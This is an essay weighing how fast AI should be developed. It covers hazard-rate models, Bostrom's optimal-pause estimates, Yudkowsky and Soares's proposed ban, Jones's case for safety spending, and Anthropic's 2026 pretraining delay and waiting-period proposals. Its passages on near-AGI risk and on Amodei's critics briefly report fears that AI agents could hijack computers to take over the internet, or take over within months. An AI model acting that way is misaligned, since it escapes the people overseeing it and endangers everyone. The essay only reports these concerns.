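If humanity takes 100 years to pass through a period of dangerous technology, with a 0.1 percent risk of catastrophe each year, the total risk is 9.5 percent. Passing through the same stages in 50 years, at the same annual risk, would reduce the total to 4.9 percent. Faster progress can lower the total risk even if it makes the next few years more dangerous by bringing risky inventions sooner.

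They also expect wealth to help. Richer people gain less from extra consumption, so they are willing to give up more of it for safety. The hazard could therefore rise and then fall, as pollution sometimes does when countries develop. The prospect of a richer future could even make people more careful today, since they would have more to lose.

The argument requires the hazard to fall towards zero eventually, since otherwise catastrophe is certain at any speed. It also requires safety measures to keep pace with dangerous technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show this with a hazard equal to (1 + t)^k × (1 + t)^(−2), where t is time in years. The first factor represents dangerous technology, and the second represents safety measures that improve at the same rate however fast technology develops. When k is 0.5, the hazard falls fast enough for humanity to have a chance of surviving forever.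 If faster development raises k to 1.5, the hazard falls too slowly and catastrophe becomes certain.

Faster AI development looks more like this second case than like a balanced advance, unless alignment research, security and regulation speed up too. The danger from AI is also mainly a transition risk, and reaching the transition sooner does not by itself reduce that risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that the effect of speed on transition risk is uncertain, and that speed can raise total risk if it adds directly to the danger, as it would in a race where companies neglect safety. Their argument supports economic growth and technologies such as vaccines better than it supports a race to superintelligence.

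AI progress may also raise background risk before anyone deploys a superintelligence. Bostrom suggests that systems just short of AGI could help people make biological weapons, fill the skies with armed drones or raise tensions enough to start a major war. If death rates change suddenly around that time, he thinks they are more likely to rise than fall, since new medicines need long trials. Amodei warned in September that within 6 to 12 months, a group of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

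In Bostrom's model, doubling the death rate once AGI is ready shortens the best pause. With AGI five years away and an initial risk of 80 percent, the best pause falls from three years to 1.3. The doubling is extreme, because the model's death rate is already much higher than the real one. It would add about 200 million deaths a year, more than three times the number of people who now die each year from all causes.

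A danger from AI, like the danger from rival developers, is a reason to hurry only if slowing down would not reduce it. A better system might protect people from dangerous models that are already widely available, and Amodei expects AI to be among the best defences against carelessly built or misused AI. But people can avoid the danger from models that don't exist yet by slowing down before building them.

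### Now, later or never

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for an international ban on developing superintelligence in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but they would also like humanity to have it one day. In an online supplement, *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?* (Yudkowsky), they argue that the choice is between rushing and taking the time to do the job properly, and they call "now or never" a false dichotomy. They say that a delay would cause deaths only if the superintelligence would not have killed those people anyway.

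They argue that even sick and dying people would have better odds if humanity held back. Biomedical research can continue without superintelligence, narrow AI tools can speed it up, and people who die before a cure arrives could have their brains preserved. They add that, as far as they know, nobody has asked the sick and dying whether they want to endanger their families for a possible cure.

Yudkowsky and Soares are right to reject the two-way choice, and Bostrom rejects it too in his own timing models. The claim about dying patients depends on how likely a launch is to kill everyone. A person with a year to live gains almost nothing from a system with a 99 percent deployment risk, and might well do better with experimental medicine. If the risk were 10 percent and the system could cure them in time, an alternative would have to be extremely good to be a better choice. Healthy people have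 more time, so they can support a delay without sharing Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty of disaster.

A ban would also have to end at some point for people now alive to benefit. Bostrom notes that the proposed treaty has no time limit, and he worries that each generation of decision-makers might find its own reasons to postpone a launch.

### Paying for safety

People can also try to make AI safer without slowing development, by spending more on safety research. Jones asks how much this would be worth to people who care only about their own lives, using Covid-19 as a benchmark. The United States gave up about 4 percent of its GDP to deal with a disease that had a mortality rate of roughly 0.3 percent, and many experts think catastrophe from AI within a decade is at least that likely.

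In his model, the best share of income to spend, divided by the share left for consumption, is

effectiveness of spending × extinction risk × value of life ÷ a year's consumption.

Jones first tries cautious numbers. He assumes that 1 percent more spending lowers the risk by 0.01 percent of its current level, that the risk is 1 percent, and that an American's remaining life is worth 180 years of consumption. Multiplying 0.01, 0.01 and 180 gives 1.8 percent of GDP a year.

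Jones's main case is more optimistic about how much spending can reduce the risk. It assumes a 1 percent risk that arrives after ten years and that spending could at most halve. Spending an entire year's GDP would achieve half of that reduction. The best choice is then to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1 percent to about 0.67 percent. When Jones varies the assumptions at random, the best level of spending still averages more than 8 percent of GDP a year. Spending is not worthwhile when the risk is low and money does little to reduce it.

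These sums depend on how effective the spending would be, which nobody has measured, and there may not be enough trained researchers to use so much money well. Even so, spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year is justified under most of the assumptions Jones tries, even if people don't care about future generations.

Spending has the greatest advantage over delay when the risk is already low. In Jones's main case, spending removes a third of a percentage point of risk. People now alive would accept a delay of about five months for a reduction of that size. If research cuts the risk by 10 percent a year, five months of it would remove less than 0.05 points from a risk of 1 percent, but almost a full point from a risk of 20 percent. Only the larger reduction would justify the delay.

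### The slowdown proposals of 2026

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. No incident prompted the decision. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from advancing its models to alignment projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

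If this postponed life-saving AI by six weeks, it would have to lower deployment risk by 0.09 percentage points to be worthwhile. But a company can keep doing research while it delays a training run. Lifland reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, dangerous capabilities arrive a median of two to three days later, which he considers a slight underestimate. If the benefits also arrive two to three days later, the delay would lose between 340,000 and 510,000 lives, equivalent to at most 0.006 percentage points of risk. For a system with a 5 percent deployment risk, the extra safety work would only have to remove about 1/800 of that risk to be worthwhile.

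The delay therefore has little downside, but it also gains very little time. Most of its benefit would have to come from better security and from the staff who changed jobs.

Amodei also proposed a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day version. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much these rules would delay superintelligence. The delay is short because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

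| Measure | Estimated delay | Deaths in that time | Cut in deployment risk needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week training delay | 2–3 days | 0.3–0.5 million | 0.004–0.006 points |
| 14-day waiting period | 37 days | 6 million | 0.08 points |
| 60-day waiting period | 126 days | 21 million | 0.26 points |
| Amodei's "extra year or two" | 1–2 years | 62–124 million | 0.8–1.5 points |

As Gould and Bostock point out, a 60-day waiting period is much shorter than the year or two that Amodei said could greatly reduce the risk. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that besides waiting periods, Amodei wants the law to block models that reach certain capability levels without matching improvements in safety. He still considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI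 first.

Amodei's critics want a much larger slowdown. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to a car driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and the 14-day wait to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems might take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. Lifland favours pausing AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international slowdown.

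A slowdown of many years has a much larger downside. Between 8 and 9 percent of people now alive will die within ten years, so on the person-affecting view a ten-year delay is worthwhile only if it lowers deployment risk by about that much. The delay could not be worthwhile if the risk is 5 percent today, but it could be if the risk is 20 percent and ten years of research would cut it to 7 percent. Someone who also counts future generations could support the delay in both cases.
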